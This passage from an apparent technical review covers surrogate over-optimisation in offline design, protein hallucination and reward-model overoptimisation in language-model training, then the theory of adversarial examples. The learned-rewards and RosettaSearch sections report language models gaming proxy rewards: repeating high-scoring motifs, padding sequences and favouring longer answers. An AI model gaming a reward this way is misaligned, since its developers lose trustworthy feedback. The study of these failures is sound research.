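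where x₀ is a design from the data, y its true score, and x₅₀ the design that 50 steps of ascent produce from it. The first term is ordinary fitting. The second pushes down the predictions for optimised designs and pushes up those for real ones, which stops the surrogate from simply lowering all its predictions. If α is too small, overestimates survive, and if it is too large, the optimiser cannot leave the data at all. Training therefore adjusts α automatically to keep the average gap between the two sets of predictions below a chosen limit. The resemblance to adversarial training of classifiers is deliberate.

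The search for a new design starts from the best one in the data and again takes 50 steps. Using the same number keeps the search inside the region where training has already pushed down the overestimates. Judged by the best of the 128 designs, conservative models were at or near the top on four of the seven tasks, with a normalised average of 0.985. The next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several surrogates, reached 0.852.

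Plain gradient ascent can also find good designs if it stops at the right moment, but an engineer who cannot test designs would not know when to stop. Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true score at every step and found that it soon fell with plain ascent but stayed high with conservative models.

Their evidence has a weakness common in this field. For the superconductor, glowing-protein and ribosome tasks, the "true" score comes from another trained model, because nobody can make and test every proposed design in a laboratory. A design that exploits an error shared by the surrogate and this second model would count as a success.

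### What newer methods add

Averaging several surrogates raised the median score on the Ant robot only from 0.134 to 0.187, which suggests that the surrogates made many of the same errors, which averaging does not remove. Fu and Levine also found that such groups can be confident and wrong when data are scarce. Their alternative method measures, for each possible score of a new design, how well a model could fit the data if that score were correct. Far from the data, many different scores fit almost equally well, so the method gives a highly uncertain prediction instead of a confident one.

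Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* that conservative models correct only the region the optimiser reaches in its first steps. They instead penalise a surrogate if small changes to its weights change its average prediction a lot. This penalty can be added to most existing methods and improved results by up to 9.6 per cent. The reasoning assumes that a small change to the weights would turn the surrogate into the true function, which is hard to check.

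Other methods change what the model learns. *ROOT* (2025) learns to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones, without maximising a surrogate's prediction. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that an optimiser only needs the surrogate to rank designs correctly. They train a surrogate on pairs of designs, one from the top fifth of the data and the other usually from the rest, and penalise it unless it scores the better design higher by a margin. Their method had the best average rank among seven recent methods across five tasks.

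Newer methods have largely fixed the cases where plain gradient ascent failed in 2021, but have added little where it already worked. On the Ant robot, the best of 128 designs scored 0.293 with plain gradient ascent, 0.941 with Lyu and colleagues' method, and 0.958 with ROOT. On superconductors, plain gradient ascent scored 0.518, and the seven recent methods scored between 0.444 and 0.514.

Lyu and colleagues also claim that in some cases no offline method can avoid over-optimistic predictions. Their theorem gives an upper limit on the ranking error, and this limit grows with the distance between the best designs and the data. An upper limit cannot show that the error must be large, so the proofs for coverage and convex functions support the claim better. Lyu and colleagues' experiment does agree with the claim. Three surrogates trained on the worst 60 per cent of points from a standard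 two-dimensional test function all ranked designs less accurately as the test extended further from the data.

### Proteins that only the predictor believed in

Checking a designed protein takes more work than checking a simulated robot, because the protein has to be made. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and AlphaFold2 is a network that predicts the shape from the sequence and gives a confidence score. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, started from random sequences and changed them over a few hundred steps to raise AlphaFold2's confidence that several copies would fold and join into a symmetrical ring. They chose 150 sequences with high confidence scores and tried to produce them in bacteria. Hardly any dissolved, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre. None of the few that dissolved slightly had both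 the right number of copies and the expected type of structure.

Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had produced adversarial sequences, and compared them to the images that activation maximisation produces from classifiers. They kept the predicted shapes, discarded the sequences, and had a second network, ProteinMPNN, write new sequences for the same kinds of shape. Of 96 new designs, 71 were produced at high levels, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per litre, and at least 21 had the right number of copies. Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022) report 73 soluble designs from the same experiment in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*. Wicky and colleagues' seven crystal structures matched the designs closely, with a median deviation of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The search had therefore found workable shapes but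 unworkable sequences for them.

The rescue alone does not prove that over-optimisation caused the failure, since ProteinMPNN learned from natural proteins and may simply favour sequences that dissolve. More direct evidence comes from RoseTTAFold2, a different structure predictor, which gave no confident prediction for most of the original sequences but did for almost all of the new ones, so the original sequences had fitted something particular to AlphaFold2. Wicky and colleagues also note that they checked only a few dozen new sequences per shape against AlphaFold2, compared with hundreds in the original search, which reduces the risk of the optimiser's curse.

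Li, Vlachos and Bryant (2025), in *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information*, tested whether a second predictor can catch such designs. They optimised short protein chains, called peptides, to bind to a target protein according to a version of AlphaFold2, changing each sequence over 1,000 rounds. They then scored the results with AlphaFold-Multimer, a related network trained separately. In the laboratory, 5 of the 13 peptides that scored well with both networks bound the target (one figure caption gives 6), compared with 2 of the 13 that scored well only with the first. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance. No score from either network cleanly separated the peptides that bound from those that did not.

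A search without gradients can find the same kind of loophole. In *RosettaSearch* (2026), language models proposed protein sequences and received AlphaFold-style confidence as a reward. The models repeated short motifs known to score well, added long runs of the amino acid alanine, and made sequences that were far too short or too long. When the prompt included the natural protein, they sometimes returned it unchanged. The researchers added written feedback that ruled out each of these tricks, but this only works for tricks that someone has noticed.

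Optimising against a predictor can also succeed. BindCraft, a widely used design program, uses AlphaFold2's gradient to adjust the sequence, with extra steps to favour solubility and broaden the search. According to the review *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning*, between 10 and 100 per cent of BindCraft's designs bound their targets, a high rate for this field. Because the rate varies so widely, laboratories still have to test the designs. *Generative machine learning for protein design* (2026) reports that AlphaFold, ESMFold (another structure predictor) and ProteinMPNN were only moderately good at separating successes from failures among tested single-chain designs.

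### Learned rewards

Many language model developers use a surrogate in the same way. People choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Here the reward model is f̂, people's real judgement is f, and the answers are the designs.

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how this goes wrong. Collecting human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used one large "gold" reward model in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and recorded the gold model's scores for the answers.

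They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become, averaged over the new model's answers. It is 0 if nothing has changed.

One of their two optimisation methods, as in the worked example, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The winner's score in the worked example grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln n, so it also grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. The other method, reinforcement learning, adjusts the language model's weights to raise the proxy score. It needed a larger KL divergence than picking the best of n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse.

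With both methods, the gold score first rises and then falls while the proxy score goes on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score's gain follows

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is back to zero at d = e^(α/β). If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, and vanishes when d is 7.4. Whatever the constants, the formula puts the point where all the gain has gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

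Such a fall fits the example with two groups, in which errors are larger far from the data and a hard search eventually selects bad candidates there. In the simple version of the optimiser's curse, errors are normal and equally large on average everywhere, so more optimisation would always bring some real gain.

A larger language model gave better answers and gained less from optimisation, but it exploited the proxy no more than a smaller one did. Its gold score peaked at a similar KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was similar. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point, a standard precaution, raised proxy scores at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve gold scores. The gold model was itself a network, so people might react differently to the same answers.

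Developers have since found ways to skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the problem remains. They had GPT-4 judge how often the model's answers beat the reference answers, and this win rate again rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the curve with half the error of a simple quadratic. A common explanation for such failures is that models learn to write longer answers because judges tend to like them. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not prevent the fall, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and those held closer to their starting point, relied more on length.

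Researchers do not yet know how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of human feedback. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple law for its effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly taken the reward model as given, without asking how far its training data allow a language model to move from its starting point. The paper treats the number of comparisons and the permitted KL divergence as separate budgets, and presents its theoretical results as a step towards accurate scaling laws.

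## How can a change too small to see alter the answer?

Optimisers usually exploit a surrogate or a reward model far from the data. But an adversarial example stays within a few brightness steps of an image that the network classifies correctly, so it needs another explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues offered a simple one in 2014. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and a tiny change to each can change the total a lot.

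### Adding up small changes

The simplest classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one class if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. The total is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who adds a change η to the input changes the total by w·η. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the total rises most if the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every term of w·η is then positive, and the total rises by

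ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of the weights. The limit on each input number does not depend on n, but the shift in the total grows in proportion to n.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If every weight has size 0.05 and the attack changes each number by 8/255, or about 0.0314, it shifts the weighted sum by 0.0314 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. If random noise instead raises or lowers each number by 8/255, about half the changes raise the sum and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the resulting shift is 0.0314 × 0.05 × √3,072, or about 0.09. The attack's shift is √n times as large, where n is the number of inputs, which here is about 55 times, although both change every number by the same amount.

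Suppose the total is the lead of one class's score over the other's. A confidence of 99 per cent corresponds to a lead of 4.6. Typical noise might lower the confidence to 98.9 per cent, while the attack lowers it to 44 per cent and reverses the answer. Random noise would match the attack only if all 3,072 of its signs happened to be the same as the attack's. This is why a network can correctly classify half of a set of heavily speckled digits and still fail on much weaker changes that an optimiser has chosen.

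A digital image that stores brightness in 255 steps discards any finer differences, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than one step. But these changes add up in a weighted sum if they all shift it in the same direction.

### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network is more than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave almost like one over short distances. Designers favour nearly linear parts because they are easy to train. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the loss L is roughly linear near an image x, then

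L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g·η

where g is the input gradient. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the worst change within the budget is

η = ε · sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method raises the estimated loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. It is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, such as logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 per cent on normal digits and 99 per cent after the attack with ε = 0.25.

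The method also worked on networks, where it is only an approximation. A maxout network is another design built from linear pieces.

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
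| RBF network with no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not directly comparable to 8/255. The best-known ImageNet example is a photograph of a panda. Changing each input value by 0.007, equal to one brightness step in the original file, was enough to change GoogLeNet's answer. This is a single picture, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

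For comparison, the last row of the table shows an RBF network, which gives a confident answer only near particular points it has stored, so its output does not keep growing as the input moves in one direction. It still made many errors under attack, but its confidence in them was very low, compared with 60.6 per cent on normal digits. RBF networks generalise poorly, however, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper networks with similar parts, every version that resisted the attack had a high error on its training data.

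Training on noisy images gave little protection, as expected from the arithmetic. One maxout network was trained on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2 per cent of the attacked digits. Another was trained on digits with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε added to each pixel, and it misclassified 90.4 per cent.

### Broad regions instead of isolated points

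The linear explanation contradicts Szegedy and colleagues' guess that adversarial examples are rare, scattered points. Any large enough change that points partly along the gradient should fool the network, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST digit along the attack direction and found that the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε.

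Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly on CIFAR-10 networks in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the network switches from one class to another. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for about 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary was usually also close in random mixtures of these directions. They counted only mixtures that kept every pixel value valid, and for the ordinary network these could be as few as 40 per cent of the mixtures.

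The linear explanation also accounts for some of the transfer between networks. If networks trained on the same pictures learn similar weights, a change that fools one should make another give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool a maxout network, then gave them to a softmax classifier with no hidden layers and to an RBF network. When both the maxout network and the softmax classifier were wrong, they gave the same label 84.6 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for the RBF network was 54.3 per cent. Linear behaviour therefore explains much of the agreement, but not all.

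### Why high dimension is not enough

The weak point in the argument is that the total, w·x, can also grow with n. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, w·x grows in proportion to n, just as w·η does. The ratio between them, which decides whether the attack succeeds, stays the same.

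To test whether a smaller change per pixel can fool a classifier when images have more pixels, researchers enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which is 51 times as many pixels. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that tries to keep its boundary as far as possible from the training images, on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Fooling them on 99 per cent of the digits required an ℓ2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, which a person can easily see.

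They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples and 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel of a 100 by 100 picture. The left half of each picture is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and gives every pixel on the right the same weight. The smallest change that takes a picture to the classifier's boundary turns the whole right half grey, and a person would also place that picture halfway between the classes.

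In the CIFAR-10 example, the attack reversed the answer because it shifted the total by 4.8 and the image's own total was only 4.6. If every pixel had contributed to the total in the same direction, with weights of size 0.05 and pixel values averaging 0.5, the total would have been about 77, and the shift would have been only 6 per cent of it. The vulnerability therefore requires the pixels' contributions to mostly cancel while the attacker's changes add up.

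Petersen and Zech (2025), in their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, turn this into a condition. Let w̄ be the weights of the true rule and w those of the trained classifier, both linear. A correctly classified image x has an adversarial example whenever

|w̄·x| / ‖w̄‖ > |w·x| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 length of w. The two sides are the image's distances from the true boundary and from the classifier's boundary. If the classifier's boundary is closer, an attacker can cross it before the picture has really changed class. If the two boundaries meet at a large angle, an attacker may manage this even when the classifier's boundary is further away. The number of inputs does not appear in the condition.

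### The tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's alternative explains how a classifier's boundary can come so close to the data without causing errors. In a simple example, one group of points lies on the left of a sheet of paper and another on the right, with hardly any vertical spread. A vertical line between them separates the groups well. If the line is rotated about its centre until it is nearly horizontal, it still separates them, because no point is far enough up or down to end up on the wrong side. But every point is now close to the line, so a small vertical move is enough to cross it. An attacker can make that move even though the data never vary that much vertically.

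They calculated that if the points follow a normal distribution whose variance is a million times smaller vertically than horizontally, tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2 per cent of them. But the tilt shrinks a typical point's distance to the boundary to about a sixth. Petersen and Zech give a more extreme example, in which the classifier correctly labels every input the data can contain. If its weights combine one part of the true direction with nine parts of a perpendicular direction in which the data do not vary, an attacker needs to move an input only about 11 per cent of the distance to the true boundary to reach the classifier's.

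Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In their experiments, the angle was large when the classifier overfitted, meaning that it fitted accidental details of its training data. They replaced 5 per cent of the black-and-white pictures with pure noise and trained two more classifiers. The one trained with regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights, had a tilt of about 3 degrees. The one trained without it classified every training picture correctly, including the noise, but had a tilt of 87 degrees. The changes that fooled this second classifier were barely visible and looked like random noise, as they do for large image networks.

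On the real 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation in steps raised the tilt from about 4 degrees to 83, and the error on new digits was lowest somewhere in between. But test accuracy can be a very poor guide to the tilt. In one experiment, Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits so that they varied equally in every direction, which greatly magnified directions in which they had hardly varied before. Although the resulting classifier had a test error of only 1.5 per cent, changes of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. Rounding errors in the calculation partly caused this, and such a classifier is also sensitive to random noise.

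All these classifiers were linear. Tanay and Griffin suggested that a curved version of the same tilting occurs in deep networks, but they did not test this. They also had no remedy, because the usual penalty reduced the tilt only when the classifier worked directly on pixel values.

Overfitting may also be too simple an explanation. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) examines only attacks that leave the true label unchanged, and how their effects change as a model's capacity grows relative to its data. In a linear model, clean accuracy and accuracy under these attacks both improved, but attacks that flip a correct answer became more common. A network with one hidden layer of 256 units behaved the same way.

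### How linear are real networks?

A ReLU network is exactly linear in pieces. Inside each piece, every ReLU stays either on or off, and the network is one weighted sum. Petersen and Zech show that if the piece around an image is large enough, an attacker can reverse the network's answer by moving a distance of just over

|Φ(x)| / ‖∇Φ(x)‖

where Φ(x) is the output whose sign decides the class and ∇Φ(x) its gradient. A small lead or a steep slope makes the distance short. The proof requires the adversarial example to lie in the same piece as the original image.

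*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents an algorithm that follows a straight line through the input space and finds every point where the network passes from one linear piece to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to two lines from each image, one to an adversarial example made with the fast gradient sign method and one to the same image with random noise of equal size. The line to the adversarial example crossed many pieces, so the network was not linear along it. In one set of ordinarily trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as the random line. The middle half of these ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so in about a quarter of cases the adversarial line crossed no more pieces per unit of distance than the random one.

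Crossing many pieces matters because their slopes differ. The gradients along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than 250 per cent on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that their results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

They have ruled out the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial example share one linear piece. The looser version requires only that the loss keep rising in roughly the direction of the first gradient, and the success of a single large step suggests that it often does. An average difference of 250 per cent could mean either that the gradient turns or that it grows longer while pointing in much the same direction.

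Paiton and colleagues found a similar pattern by measuring how sharply the decision boundary bends. It bent more along the directions their attack had found than along randomly chosen ones, and it was flatter in adversarially trained networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, though they couldn't tell whether this caused the resistance or resulted from it.

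These results are awkward for the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear", since the more robust networks are the more linear ones. The arithmetic behind the claim still holds. A worst-case change raises a linear function by ε times the sum of the sizes of its slopes, so a linear function can still be robust if its slopes are small. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) discusses both linearity and tilting as explanations and proposes another, based on the number of dimensions in the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class.

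### What theorems about random networks prove

A neural network usually starts training with random weights. Untrained networks are much easier to analyse theoretically than trained ones, and high dimension is enough to make them vulnerable.

If a weighted sum has weights with random signs, the weights are nearly at right angles to any given image, so the pixels' contributions mostly cancel. The total then grows only with √n, while the attacker's shift grows with n, so Tanay and Griffin's objection no longer applies. With 3,072 weights of size 0.05 and typical pixel values of 0.5, the total is usually around 1.4, and an attacker can reverse its sign by changing each pixel value by just over two brightness steps. The ℓ2 size of this change is about ‖x‖/√n, the size of one typical pixel value, however many pixels there are.

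Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for whole networks. They studied random, fully connected networks in which each layer is much smaller than the one before. For any fixed input and almost any such network, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the output. Later work by Bartlett and colleagues and by Montanari and Wu removed the requirement that layers shrink.

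Image networks are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to these networks with a geometric argument. If the first layer's weights are random in every direction, rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new weights. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. So if the output is positive for about half of all rotations and negative for the rest, almost every input has a close neighbour with the opposite output. The argument proves that the neighbour exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

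Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step can find such a change. The step reverses the network's output with a probability of at least 95 per cent, and it need only be about as long as the shortest step that could reverse the output of a random weighted sum. A simplified version of the proof, which follows the gradient continuously, has three parts.

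1. The output at the starting image is probably small, between −a and a.
2. The gradient there probably has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient probably changes by no more than C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore moves the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to take it past zero. The third part is the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues assumed, proved here for random weights. It holds because no single unit contributes much of the gradient when the picture has many positions.

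The theorems' assumptions only partly match ordinary pictures. Daniely and Mehalel assume a constant number of layers and a smooth replacement for the ReLU. Their theorem and Daniely's result for ReLU networks both require the number of values at each input position to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, but a colour photograph has three values per pixel, whatever its size.

The theorems prove that a tiny change can reverse a random network's output, although such a network has no right answers to lose. This shows that vulnerability does not have to come from the data or from a flaw in training. But training changes the weights. It can align them with the images so that contributions no longer cancel, or tilt the boundary closer to the data. Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that the near-linearity in the proof often fails in trained networks. Paiton and colleagues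 found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary and the boundary's curvature far more than the network's design or its test accuracy did. There are fewer theorems for trained networks. Daniely cites two, by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues, both for networks with only two layers.

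## Do the failures lie outside the region of normal data?

Training changes a network's random starting weights only in response to the training data, and those data occupy a tiny part of the input space. If you choose the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image at random, you almost always get coloured static rather than a photograph. Photographs vary in far fewer ways. A car can turn, come closer or change colour, and the light can fade, but the pixels cannot all change independently.

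Many researchers therefore assume that normal images lie on or near a thin, curved surface inside the input space, called the data manifold. Its dimension is the number of independent ways to change an image slightly and still have a normal image. These are called on-manifold directions, while off-manifold directions lead away from the surface at right angles. For example, a thread hanging in a three-dimensional room has one on-manifold direction, along its length, and two independent off-manifold directions.

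For images, the gap between the number of inputs and the dimension of the data manifold is much larger. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) used three methods to estimate the manifold's dimension. They got 13 to 38 for MNIST, which has 784 inputs, and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Every estimate leaves thousands of off-manifold directions for CIFAR-10. Because the manifold curves, a linear subspace needs more dimensions to hold the same images. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) found that 98 linear dimensions capture 90 per cent of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 capture 95 per cent.

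The last 5 per cent is spread over the remaining directions, so real images vary a little in almost all of them, and being off the manifold is partly a matter of degree. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) accordingly distinguishes on-manifold from off-manifold directions by how much the data vary along them, and links vulnerability to how hard the classes are to separate on the manifold.

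### What the training data leave unset

A classifier that resists every change of length up to ε has to be right everywhere within ε of the manifold. This region is a tube around the manifold, and the tube has as many dimensions as the input space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, calculated how much of the tube lies within ε of a training image. For n training images on a manifold with k dimensions and volume V, in an input space with d dimensions, the share is at most about

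(2π/(d − k))^(k/2) · εᵏ · n / V

Suppose the data manifold is a flat square sheet 20 units wide, with 225 training points in a regular grid and ε = 1. Every point on the sheet is then within 1 of a training point. But the balls of radius 1 around the training points fill at most about 3.6 per cent of the tube, the region within 1 of the sheet, if the sheet lies in a space of 100 dimensions, and 0.7 per cent in 500. In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge, where the balls have narrowed almost to nothing. So a network can classify every point on the sheet and in the balls correctly and still be wrong in most of the tube.

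They tested the effect of the gap on two circles, one inside the other, with 1,000 training points on each. They then added input dimensions in which every point had the value zero. These extra dimensions carried no information, but ordinarily trained networks became steadily easier to fool as more were added. The attacks mostly pointed away from the circles. With one extra dimension, 88 per cent of them came within 10 degrees of a right angle to the circle, compared with about 11 per cent expected for random directions. With 500 extra dimensions the figure was 93 per cent, but this is not evidence that attacks favour such directions, because almost every random direction in a space that large is that close to a right angle.

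A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, almost perfectly withstood the attacks made for the networks, regardless of the number of spare dimensions. By Pythagoras' theorem, a move at right angles to the plane of the circles adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so it cannot change which one is closest. The spare dimensions therefore give an attacker extra directions to move in, but a classifier is vulnerable to those moves only if they change its output.

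Melamed and colleagues show why a network's output does change there. They studied two-layer networks of the form

N(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ·max(0, wₘ·x)

and trained only the first-layer weights, w₁ to wₘ. Each training step changes a unit's weights by a multiple of the training inputs. If the training data all lie in a flat subspace, every step lies in that subspace too. The part of the weights at right angles to it keeps its random starting value throughout training. This leftover part has no effect on normal inputs, so nothing in the training loss corrects it, but it changes the output as soon as an input leaves the subspace.

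They prove that at any input in the subspace, the slope of the output in the off-subspace directions is very probably at least

√( (a/2) · (ℓ/d) )

where a is the share of units that are active for that input and ℓ/d is the share of dimensions outside the subspace. If half the units are active and 97 per cent of the dimensions are spare, the slope is at least 0.49. A steep slope does not guarantee an adversarial example, so they also prove that one exists, and that a single direction works for every input in the subspace. This second proof requires far more spare dimensions than hidden units. With an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, it covers networks of only about eight units. They regard this as a limit of their proof technique.

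The explanation suggests that starting from smaller random weights, or adding a penalty that shrinks all weights a little at every step, could help. Melamed and colleagues tested the first remedy on a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. With smaller starting weights in the first layer, an attacker had to move inputs further off the subspace to succeed, but attacks within it were almost unaffected.

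Haldar and colleagues object that the leftover weights matter only because training stops early. If training continues, the weights that fit the data grow without limit while the leftover part stays the same, so its relative effect vanishes. They propose a different mechanism, based on the fact that real data never lie exactly in a subspace. In their model, each cluster of images has a small random offset from the subspace. The offset helps identify the cluster, so training makes the weights depend on it, and an attacker can then imitate it. For two-layer networks trained to convergence, they prove that the change needed to fool the network shrinks as the dimension gap grows, and that its ℓ∞ size tends to zero. They infer that enlarging images without adding detail makes networks more vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging digits did not make their classifier easier to fool, but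 that classifier was linear.

### The dimpled manifold

These proofs concern very simple networks and data. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an account of how any network's decision boundary develops. They compare the data manifold to a flat sheet floating in the middle of a box, with red and blue points scattered over it. In their account, the boundary becomes a second sheet lying almost flat against the first, rather than vertical walls between the colours. Early in training the boundary moves close to the whole manifold, which they call clinging. It then slowly forms shallow dimples, passing just below the red points and just above the blue ones.

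A boundary like this puts every training point on the correct side without sharp bends, provided the network's output changes steeply in the vertical direction. That steepness also means that a short vertical move crosses the boundary. On this account, adversarial changes look like noise because a change that makes the network label a cat as guacamole runs at right angles to the directions in which real guacamole differs from real cats, so it contains nothing green or mushy.

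Training runs on small artificial datasets show both phases clearly. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, as the theorems about random networks predict. For large inputs, then, most of the closeness may not come from clinging.

For real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold by training autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. They treated the rebuilt images as the manifold, then measured how an ℓ2 attack divides between on-manifold and off-manifold directions. The last two columns of the table compare the distance an attack needed when confined to one kind of direction with the distance an unrestricted attack needed.

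| Images | Manifold dimensions | Length of attack ÷ length of its on-manifold part | Same ratio for a random direction | Effect due to on-manifold part | Distance on the manifold | Distance off the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.68 | 7 | 8% | 3.6 times | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 4% | 6.2 times | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 2% | 5.7 times | 1.02 times |

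An attacker restricted to off-manifold directions has to move an input almost no farther than an unrestricted attacker, while one restricted to the manifold has to move it about four to six times as far. On CIFAR-10, the average on-manifold distance is 1.87, well beyond the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On the small images, only the on-manifold changes made visual sense, such as shortening a plane's wings to make a bird or opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2.

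If the network is roughly linear over such short distances, these measurements all follow from the ratio r in the third column. The on-manifold part then supplies 1/r² of the effect, and an attack confined to the manifold has to go r times as far. For CIFAR-10, r = 5.59 gives 3.2 per cent and 5.6 times, close to the measured 4 per cent and 6.2 times. The ratio is about what a random direction would give, slightly higher on CIFAR-10 and lower on the other two. The networks' gradients therefore seem to be spread over all directions, largely regardless of the manifold, and most of the effect comes from off-manifold directions because there are so many of them. This fits the idea that training leaves the slope in those directions unset, but it is weak evidence for the dimpled account's claim that training makes them especially steep.

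The manifold estimates are also rough. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, each autoencoder learned only two classes. The reconstructed CIFAR-10 images differed from the originals by an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88, while an ordinary attack needed a change of only about 0.3. Shamir and colleagues hope the shared shape of the manifold will explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, but they leave the question open.

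### Attacks that stay on the manifold

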